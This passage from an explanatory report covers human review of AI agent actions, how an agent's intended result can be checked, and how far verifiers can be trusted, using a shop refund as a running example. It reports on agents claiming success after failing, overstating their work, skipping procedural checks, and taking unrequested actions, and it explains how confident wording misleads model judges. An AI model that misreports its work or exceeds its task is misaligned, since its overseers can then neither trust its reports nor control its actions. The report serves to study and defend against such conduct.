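The model escalated all seven overreach actions, and people then approved 46 per cent of those prompts. They were no stricter than the group that had to decide on every action, although they saw eight fewer harmless prompts. Yan's prompts described each action in neutral language and didn't recommend a decision, so participants didn't know the model had singled it out. A prompt with the warning "you did not ask for this" might have worked better, but Yan didn't test one.

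The model had also escalated three of the 11 necessary actions, and those three would not have happened if its objections had been final. With people deciding, 97 per cent of the necessary actions went ahead. This recovered most of the necessary work that the model had held up, but lost nearly half of the protection against overreach. That may be a reasonable trade for small purchases, but it probably isn't for irreversible actions.

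Approving overreach is not always a mistake. In the model-escalation group, 37 of 44 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 13 approved the public post about their travels. Once someone approves the call, it is authorised, and they may be glad of it. Yan judges overreach by the assigned task, which is easier to define than what each participant would have wanted. Excluding the airport call lowers the approval rate for the model's escalations from 46 to 40 per cent.

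Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so the system asked them to approve most of the overreach actions, and they approved two-thirds of those. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The "ask" rules don't explain why participants then approved more than the other groups did. Some of the difference may come from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which left those prompts to more permissive participants. But selection can't explain why this group stopped the least overreach overall, since that result includes actions blocked by "never" rules. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the difference.

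After adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than the model-escalation group (3 to 26). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The groups were not entirely random, because Yan first assigned participants at random and then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, which was smaller than the others. These later recruits don't seem to have created the effect. In the original random sample, the standing-rules group had only 16 people after exclusions, but it still blocked less overreach than the other two groups, by 25 and 19 points, though with wide confidence intervals.

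The study was also limited because it was an online simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at risk. The model's perfect record comes from a single decision about each of seven scripted actions, so a reviewer that catches only 60 per cent of overreach in the long run could get seven out of seven by luck.

### Harm in real sessions

Real use would be a better test than either study, if the sessions were comparable. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm about as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

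Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained an action that was at or above that level and that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 per cent, and auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose 12 in every 10,000 sessions cause serious unrequested harm in both modes, and the pipeline flags all 12. If it flags 190 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 500 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish the numbers needed to check this, such as how many sessions each mode had and how many the pipeline flagged.

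Users also chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier projects, where we would expect more harm with any reviewer. If cautious developers prefer manual approval, the choice could bias the result the other way. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't establish that changing a user's mode would reduce harm.

### What earlier experiments found

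Long before the current agents, researchers had found that people working with AI can do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

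Most of the tasks were decisions, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input. The average covers two situations with very different results. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the combination performed 0.54 worse than the AI, but when the person was better, it performed 0.46 better than the person.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research project, in which the AI had the same accuracy:

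| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the person and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the bird images. Together they came close to that limit for birds but fell well short for reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In Anthropic's test, the classifier was far better than people at recognising dangerous commands, so the test is probably closer to the hotel reviews than to the bird images.

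Most of these experiments involved older AI that classified or predicted rather than generating text. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI. It covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the 0.35 figure rests on much less evidence than the 0.53. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20.

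AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new review, while people checked samples of 30 papers at each step. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this result doesn't establish accuracy, because different models can make similar errors.

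Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This comparison was exploratory and can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance, which is too few to settle the question.

People and AI can do better together than either does alone, even when the AI is stronger. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check whether requests for default judgments meet the legal requirements. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. The assistant alone did better than unassisted people on every requirement, but people using it generally did better than either. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. This may be partly because checking a document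 against stated requirements gives reviewers something definite to look up.

### Testing the whole arrangement

Because an agent's own accuracy doesn't determine how well the pair performs, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose evaluating the agent, the escalation rule and the reviewers as one system. In the version they tested, the agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. Software accepts the result if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. The system's reliability is:

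R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people resolve correctly. An organisation sets a target for R and chooses the threshold that meets it with the least review. It then fixes the threshold and tests it on new cases. The system qualifies only if the lower 95 per cent confidence bound for R reaches the target.

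Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of the cases used to set the thresholds and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. But to qualify at a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 per cent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong than GPT-5.4's was.

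With Sonnet 5, the software accepted 70.4 per cent of cases, and about 84 per cent of those were correct. Its estimated reliability of 85.6 per cent also depends on the assumption that people would correctly resolve 90 per cent of the cases they reviewed, which Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if people resolved at least 68 per cent correctly, while GPT-5.4 would need at least 81 per cent.

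People might not reach those rates, because the cases that make an agent unsure may be hard for them too. Reviewers also never see the roughly 16 per cent of accepted cases where Sonnet 5 was confident and wrong. A shop could use the same formula for refunds, but it would first have to measure h on the refunds its supervisor receives, under her usual workload.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a similar arrangement using measured human ratings of whether statements were factually correct. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, individual people 75.1 per cent, and a majority vote of people 80.6 per cent. Accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent when the majority vote decided the cases where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower and the AI decided the rest. People's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the cases that were difficult for the AI. The gain was modest, and it required several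 people to rate each difficult case.

### Where a person still adds something

A reviewer with less overall skill than the software can still help if she has information it lacks. The radiologists described earlier did better when they received contextual information that the AI didn't have. People may also look for different things than software does. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared comments on research papers and found that AI reviewers listed many specific technical problems, while people focused on broader questions. In the shop, the software can compare the refund with the order, while the supervisor can call the customer.

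To use that information, she needs to see some of the actions the software allowed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the software flagged only 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 met it if people also carried out ordinary checks on unflagged cases. These numbers depend on assumed rates of detection and correction, but they show why random checks of allowed actions are useful when a filter misses a lot.

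In the same simulation, no one reviewed a flagged case again after a person had dealt with it, so any error that person failed to correct remained. Rechecking some of the flagged refunds that the supervisor released would help catch such errors.

Giving the person more time probably helps too, although the evidence is indirect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research on images altered to fool AI classifiers. The alterations measurably affected people only under severe time limits, and even then much less than they affected the classifiers. The research was about recognising images, not judging refunds, but it suggests that a person who has to decide in a second is more likely to be fooled by what fools the AI, and so adds less as a second check.

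Reviewers can take that time if they have fewer and more serious decisions to make. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite the results of its own study. In such cases, a person who can stop an action the software has allowed adds a chance, even if a small one, of preventing harm. Whether she can also release actions the software has blocked is a separate decision, and the shop could require a second person to agree before she does. The shop might leave 60-dollar refunds to the software and give the supervisor ten minutes, the customer's messages and the order history for each refund above 500 dollars.

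## How can one tell that an intended action took place?

A supervisor may spend ten minutes approving a 600-dollar refund and still not know whether the customer received it. The agent will probably report that the refund is complete, but agents sometimes report this when it isn't. To find out, the shop has to write down beforehand what should be true after the refund, then check that against records the agent didn't produce.

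### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on two benchmarks where software can inspect the final state of a simulated system. In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 of them (36 per cent), the agent claimed to have completed an action. In 753, it passed the customer to a person or admitted that it hadn't finished, and the rest were unclear. A person checked 200 of these classifications and found that 91.5 per cent were right.

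Sorting by wording can mislead, because a message can truthfully describe one action in a task that failed for another reason. AppWorld avoids this problem by having agents record "success" or "fail" for the whole task in a database when they finish. The agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and programmed tests then check what changed in the apps. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425, or 75.8 per cent.

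That figure covers only part of AppWorld. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, and also left out 3,120 runs with no recorded status. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old, so the figure may not apply to current agents.

The share of failures that were false successes varied widely even among newer models. On tau2-bench, it was 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this reasoning often consisted of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check that it had.

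The share of failures that were false successes also seemed to depend on the type of task. It was 45 per cent in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in the shop tasks, but only 3 per cent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, but cautions that only one domain allowed it, with 15 false successes, and that this domain differed from the others in more than one way.

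### What misled the model judges

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench, each with five sets of instructions. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the record without the agent's last message.

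The judges relied too much on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't solve the problem, and Sonnet still scored only 0.63.

AppWorld's agents write no closing message, so the judges had to tell false successes from admitted failures using only the list of calls. They tended to treat a long, complicated list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data. GPT-4o got the best result, 0.54, after Advani told it that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change.

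A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of tau2-bench runs did better than the judges. The 10 per cent of runs it ranked as most suspicious contained 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. But half of its flags were wrong, and when Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, its answer changed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. Advani recommends using it only to choose which runs to review, and checking the final state directly when the stakes are high. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but they will have the same difficulty if the record of a run doesn't show the final state.

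### Robots that stop before the task is done

The same problem occurs when the result is physical. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two current agents on 30 simulated robot tasks, such as building a house from a picture. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared the task complete in 82.1 per cent of its failed episodes, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9 per cent.

Someone who has just received a success message needs a different figure, the share of success messages that are false. That share was lower, at 26.0 per cent for Claude Code and 21.8 per cent for Codex, because both agents succeeded in most episodes. On tau2-bench, it would be about 7 per cent if every successful run also ended with a claim of success.

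The agents had often already received evidence of the failure. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh copy of a model the last camera images the agent had seen. It recognised the failure in 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's. Codex had made 92.1 per cent of its false claims without looking again, although the judge was the same model. These judges probably did better than Advani's because they saw images of the result rather than reading an account of how the agent had worked.

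Another robot benchmark found lower rates of false success claims. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tells agents to state whether they succeeded when they stop. Three agents falsely claimed success in 3 of 20 (15.0 per cent), 13 of 38 (34.2 per cent) and 11 of 41 (26.8 per cent) of their failed attempts. The benchmark separately counts attempts that ended without a claim, because an agent that runs out of time may never have judged the result. The tasks and agents differ from those in RUIBench, so the lower rates don't establish that asking for an explicit answer helps.

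Agents can also finish a task without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but didn't report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving instead. Gemini-3.1-Pro made the same mistake only four times. So a missing success message is weak evidence that nothing happened. A clerk who treats it as proof may, for example, pay a refund twice.

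### Real work with a false report

An agent may do genuine work and still describe the result wrongly. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions that developers had chosen to log publicly. In 162 of them (37 per cent), at least one claim contradicted the session's records or went beyond what they supported. A task can succeed even if its report contains a false claim, so this figure is not the rate at which tasks failed.

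Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. The agent had overstated what its work achieved in 69 per cent of these claims, misreported an action, a number or a test result in 13 per cent, given a faulty technical explanation in 12 per cent, and used evidence that belonged to something else in 8 per cent. Some claims fall into more than one group. The collection contains only errors that users noticed, so less noticeable errors are probably underrepresented.

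In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. In another, an agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had run on the old one. The tests and the health check did run, but neither showed that the intended result had occurred.

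A model can detect many such errors if it compares each claim with the records. A detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 per cent when they simply asked the same model to look for them. However, the detector reads the record of the coding session, so it can't detect a change in the live system that isn't in that record.

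For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated tasks, and sorted 6,623 complaints into 23 categories. In 10.3 per cent of the complaints, the agent had misreported what it did. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all. Another 7.5 per cent concerned actions outside the task.

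These percentages don't measure how often agents misreport their work, as Mittal and colleagues point out. In their survey of 73 experienced users, the failures participants had encountered most often differed from those that appeared most often on Reddit. Participants also considered the more serious failures harder to notice, so complaints are a poor substitute for checking.

The percentages in these studies have different denominators, so they can't be ranked against each other:

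| Study | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Failed customer-service runs in which the last message claimed a completed action | 36% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Failed runs with an explicit status, where that status was "success" | 75.8% |
| Bai and colleagues | Failed robot episodes that the agent declared complete | 82.1% and 70.9% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Failed robot attempts in which the agent claimed success | 15.0% to 34.2% |
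| Yang and colleagues | Coding reports with at least one false or unsupported claim, whether or not the task failed | 37% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Complaints that concerned misreported actions | 10.3% |

### Checking the result step by step

Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable when evidence outside the model's own account can confirm that the work succeeded and complied with policy, and what important side effects it had. An organisation can collect this evidence in seven steps.

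1. Write the postconditions before the action. A postcondition is a statement that must be true afterwards if the action did what the requester intended. The list should include what must stay the same and when the agent should do nothing. If the shop's rules forbid a refund, for example, a correct result is no refund and an explanation to the customer.
2. Record the starting state. Otherwise the shop can't tell whether a refund in the ledger is new, or whether the agent or the customer cancelled another order.
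3. Log the call, with its exact inputs, the time, the response and an identifier that links it to the resulting entry.
4. Read the result from the authoritative record, which is the one the organisation would rely on in a dispute. For a refund, this is the payment ledger. The reading should be done by software other than the agent, using a login that can't change anything.
5. Compare the record with each postcondition, and mark the postcondition true, false or unknown.
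6. Look for changes nobody requested by comparing the starting and final states of everything the agent's login could have changed.
7. Accept the result, repair what is missing, reverse what is wrong, or escalate the case to a person.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends the answer "unknown", used in step 5, because some systems take time to show a change. The paper also requires checks to be read-only, so that software can repeat them without causing side effects. When a result is free text, such as the content of an email, a language model may have to judge whether the postcondition holds, and it can make mistakes.

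Benchmarks can combine steps 5 and 6. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), once the agent has finished, the evaluating software compares the final database with one produced by replaying a correct run. This one comparison can reveal both missing and unwanted changes. A shop can do the same on a test copy of its database, but it usually has no correct run to replay for live requests.

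### The refund, worked through

For the 60-dollar kettle refund, the shop writes these postconditions and records the starting state before the agent begins:

| Postcondition | Record to read | Before | Expected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order has exactly one refund, for 60 dollars | Payment ledger | No refund | One refund of 60 dollars |
| The refund goes to the original card | Payment ledger | No refund | Original card, not store credit |
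| The bank has paid the money to the card | Bank's settlement report | No payment | Paid within five working days |
| The customer has been sent one correct email | Mail server's log and the email itself | No email | One email with the right amount and card |
| The other order is unchanged | Order database | Open | Open |
| The customer has no new vouchers or credit | Customer account | None | None |

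The agent then makes its calls and reports that everything is done. An hour later, the ledger has one 60-dollar refund to the right card, the email is correct, and nothing else has changed. The bank hasn't paid yet, so that postcondition is unknown. The shop shouldn't accept the task as complete or send the refund again. It keeps the case open and checks the settlement report after five working days, a limit invented for this example. If the bank has rejected the payment because the card expired, the postcondition is false, and a clerk has to ask the customer for another way to pay.

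The same list shows the double payment described earlier, in which the agent gets no reply in time and sends the refund request again. The postcondition specifies exactly one 60-dollar refund because a check for at least one would pass even if the customer had been refunded twice.

If the extra refund is still pending, the shop can cancel it. If the bank has paid both refunds, recovering the money may mean charging the customer's card, which nobody has authorised, so the case should go to a person. The other findings call for smaller responses. For example, if only the email is missing, the agent should send it without repeating the whole task.

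### Preventing the duplicate

More careful reasoning wouldn't reliably have prevented the second refund. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), the problem takes this form:

O(refund made) = O(refund not made)

Here O is what the agent can observe. The agent observes a timeout whether or not the payment service has made the refund, but it should stop if the refund was made and try again if it wasn't. A better model might guess correctly more often, but it can't guarantee the right choice without more information or a different tool.

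One solution is for the agent to check the ledger before it tries again. Another is to make a repeated request harmless by attaching the same identifier to both requests and having the payment service pay only once for each identifier. Engineers call such an operation idempotent. The second solution is safer if the ledger is slow to update, because an agent that checks too early may find no refund and pay again.

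Wang tested tools with such protection by dropping the reply after the action had taken effect. Across 72 matched pairs of runs, the protected tools reduced duplicate effects by 57 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 38 to 76). In a smaller test with a persistent database, the weaker tools produced nine duplicates and the protected tools produced none.

### Why confirming each action does not confirm the task

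Suppose the shop confirms that the payment service accepted the refund and that the mail server sent the email. The email could still promise store credit when the money went to the card. The agent could also have chosen the wrong order at the start, with every later call working perfectly on that order. Checking each call separately would not catch either error, because the error lies in how the actions fit together or in what they were for.

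Bai and colleagues found the same limitation with robots. They added automatic checks after the robot grasped or placed an object. One version reported failed actions to the agent, and another also retried them. Each version ran for 60 episodes, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Failed episodes | Failed episodes declared complete |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
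| Failed actions reported | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The percentage of failed episodes that agents declared complete fell, but the number of these false claims hardly changed. The percentage was lowest with retries, mainly because more episodes failed. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the differences, but there is no sign that checking individual actions helped agents complete more tasks.

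Inaccurate checks explain only part of this. The checks agreed with human labels 88.6 per cent of the time, although they were better at judging grasps than placements. In a separate test on a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them and declared the task complete. A row of upright dominoes can still fail if the gaps are too wide.

The task therefore needs its own postconditions. For the shop, the customer must get 60 dollars back once, receive correct information about the refund, and keep the other order. Checks on single actions are still useful because they show where a failed task went wrong and can stop an agent from building on an early mistake.

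An agent can also reach the correct final state while breaking the rules. Advani cites a 2026 study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who examined runs that an earlier version of tau2-bench had counted as successful. Between 27 and 78 per cent of them broke a procedural rule, for example by skipping a required policy check. The shop's agent might make the right refund without first confirming the customer's identity, and the ledger would look the same. To detect this, the shop has to check the log of calls against its rules, as well as checking the final state against the postconditions.

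### A controlled test of postcondition checks

Wang also tested whether access to postcondition checks makes agents' final claims more accurate. The experiment used pairs of runs with the same task, model and starting state. The test software was designed to tell the agent that an action had succeeded when it had failed, or failed when it had succeeded. The agent could check the actual state in only one run of each pair.

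Across 144 pairs, checking reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 per run, or 28 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 18 to 38). The benefit depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Reduction in incorrect final claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 percentage points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35 percentage points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol already reported cautiously and avoided these wrong claims without the check, so adding it brought no improvement. Caution may be enough to keep a report accurate, but it doesn't establish whether the action took place. If an agent reports that it can't confirm a refund, somebody still has to look in the ledger to find out whether it was issued.

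Checking seemed to help more when an action had only partly worked. In 27 further pairs where the reported result overstated what the agent had completed, access to the actual state raised the accuracy of final claims by 52 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 78). For example, a tool might return "success" when the agent has refunded only one of two items.

Wang caused all of these errors deliberately, so the results show how much checking helps when a tool gives a wrong answer, not how often tools do so in practice. A shop whose payment service rarely returns a wrong result would see a much smaller overall improvement. Wang also measured the accuracy of the agent's claim, and a more accurate claim doesn't fix a failed refund unless someone acts on it.

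### Where the procedure stops

Some effects leave no record that the organisation can read. The mail server's log shows that an email went out, but not whether the customer read or understood it. If the agent sent the customer's address to a stranger, the shop may be able to see the message but not what the stranger did with the address. Physical results can also be hard to observe. In one of Bai and colleagues' tasks, a two-centimetre misalignment in a folded T-shirt spanned only about eight pixels in the main camera's image.

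When the shop can't observe an outcome directly, it can check the nearest thing it can observe and state what remains unconfirmed. "The mail server accepted the email" is a weaker postcondition than "the customer knows about the refund", but the shop can test it. If the difference matters, a clerk can phone the customer. Similarly, the shop can search for unrequested changes only in systems whose earlier and later states it can compare.

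Late effects are easier to deal with, provided someone remains responsible for the case after the agent has finished. Each unknown postcondition needs a time for the next check and a person who decides what to do if it is still unknown. *Verified Tool Calls* warns that an overly strict check may trigger unnecessary retries, so treating "not yet" as "failed" can do harm. Treating "not yet" as "succeeded" would hide the bank's rejection of the expired card. A result can also change after a correct check, for instance if the bank returns a payment a week later.

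Mittal and colleagues note that people delegate tasks in general terms and leave the agent to decide how to carry them out. The intended result can therefore be unclear before the agent starts. When a clerk asks the agent to "sort out this customer's complaint", the agent could propose postconditions for the clerk to approve, such as one 60-dollar refund, one email and no voucher. They would then settle whether the customer gets a voucher before any money moves, and the shop would have specific results to check.

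Other goals can't be made this precise without losing their meaning. The shop can't tell from its records whether an apology was sincere or whether it treated the customer fairly. It can still check that the agent stayed within limits, such as paying no more than 60 dollars and leaving the other order alone, but a person has to read the apology and decide whether it is good enough.

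## How far can the checks themselves be trusted?

A verifier is a program, AI model or person that judges whether an agent carried out a task correctly. Like the controls that act beforehand, verifiers can pass a wrong result or reject a correct one. In tests from 2026, fixed programs passed runs that completed the task but also changed something else, a carefully designed AI verifier rejected about a third of good runs, and programmers failed to fix most of the defects that caused no visible failure.

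Verifiers make different mistakes largely because they work from different evidence. For the shop's refund agent, the differences might look like this:

| Verifier | Evidence it works from | A wrong result it could pass | A correct result it could reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | The records and fields its author chose | A second refund, if the program only looks for one of the right amount | An accurate email, if the program expects particular wording |
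| AI model | Usually the record of the run, such as messages, tool calls and screenshots | A refund that the agent described confidently but never made | A refund that went through, but whose confirmation appears in no screenshot |
| Person | Whatever she opens and understands in the time available | A refund to the wrong card, if she checks only the amount | A valid refund of a kind she hasn't seen before |

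### Programs that check only the requested change

An agent's confident closing message can't mislead a program that reads the ledger, but the program checks only what its author specified. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested how much this limitation matters in two benchmarks. AppWorld is the set of simulated apps that Advani used. In WorkArena, agents use a web browser to fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a business software product.

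Abrich edited each benchmark's own correct solution by hand. Some edits left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, while others completed the work but added an unrequested change. Abrich then ran each edited version through the benchmark's normal actions, and a separate check read the resulting records before the verifier graded the run. Abrich counted a miss only if the verifier passed the run and the separate check confirmed the wrong effect.

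In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last call that wrote data, to add a change. Abrich tried this on 48 tasks, three versions of each of 16 types. The repeat demonstrably added a change to the data in 15 runs, and the verifier caught nine of these and passed six.

All six misses came from two types of task. In one, the agent had to request payment from coworkers who owed a share of a work dinner. The correct run sent three requests, and the edited run sent a fourth to someone who had already received one. The verifier matched each new request to an expected share by its recipient and never counted the requests, so the duplicate passed. In the other, the edited run added the same song to a queue twice.

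When Abrich added a count for each of these two types, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs. The new tests also passed all 13 runs by real agents that the original tests had passed. However, the counts don't detect side effects other than duplicates. In one of those 13 runs, the agent also started playing the music without being asked, and neither version of the tests caught it.

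WorkArena already has a check for unrequested changes. A script on the form page sets a flag when a field outside the task changes, but the flag is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

Running the verifier after every field helped only partly. It caught all 12 runs that filled in the extra field first. When the extra field came last, it caught the four runs where that field was a drop-down list but missed all eight where it was a text field or a link to another record. The browser reports a change to those two kinds of field only when the user moves on, and here the next step was the submit button, so the flag probably appeared just before the page disappeared. A repaired copy that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and passed all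 12 correct ones.

Both verifiers were good at catching missing and incorrect work. They rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and in the other nine the omission did no harm because the form's default value was already right. They were worse at checking that nothing else had changed.

These counts don't give a miss rate for ordinary use, because Abrich read the verifiers' code before choosing the edits and 48 of the 84 planned WorkArena comparisons produced no valid result. Abrich also runs a company that makes software for checking automated actions. The duplicates are realistic, though. In AppWorld's published agent runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request made the same call twice. All 29 failed the tests, so none of them passed when it shouldn't have.

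### Correct work that programs reject

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the opposite error by examining 150 runs that the programs behind five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had satisfied the request. In one of these, the program rejected a correct list of five recommended books. In another seven runs, the task was impossible, for instance because it asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. In total, 15.3 per cent of the verdicts were wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 22).

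That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken. Calculating a false alarm rate would also require the number of correct runs that the programs passed, which Dong and colleagues didn't count.

None of the 24 WorkArena rejections in the sample was clearly wrong, but WorkArena's verifier passed all 36 of Abrich's extra-field runs when called after submission. So a shop that reviewed only the refunds its program rejected could conclude that the program was nearly perfect, even though the program missed a whole class of errors.

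### An AI verifier that separates process from outcome

A fixed program works best when its author knows in advance which records will show whether the intended action occurred. Many tasks have several acceptable results, and an AI model can judge these more flexibly. But *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that the text of a run may not contain the decisive evidence, such as what happened to a file. Advani found that confident claims can also mislead model judges.

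Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more careful design, which they call the Universal Verifier. It works in five main steps:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the request alone, before it receives the run. In earlier versions, one call wrote and scored the criteria together, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done.
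2. The software rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and analyses the most relevant ones. This makes it less likely to overlook an error message that appeared briefly in the middle of a long run.
3. A model scores the criteria from the agent's text and actions, then again with the screenshots. If the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, the screenshots take precedence.
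4. A separate pass looks for lasting changes that nobody requested.
5. The verifier judges whether the user got the result they wanted.

The process score rates how well the agent carried out the parts of the task on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The two can differ when something outside the agent's control goes wrong. If the shop's payment service is down and the agent reports this clearly, the agent can earn full marks for process even though the outcome is a failure. The shop's staff then know to repair the payment service instead of the agent.

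The side-effect pass is necessary because criteria written from the request can't cover everything an agent might add. In one run, the user asked the agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. An unrequested change like this almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only partly.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's outcome judgements with people's. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

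κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Human labels | Runs | Failed runs passed | Good runs rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | 140 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |
| Outside annotators, after seeing the verifier's verdict | 106 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |
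| The same annotators, before seeing it | 106 | 5% | 62% | 0.39 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. For the two outside annotators, this holds only for the labels they gave after reading the verifier's reasoning. When they judged independently, their kappa was 0.57 with each other but only 0.39 with the verifier.

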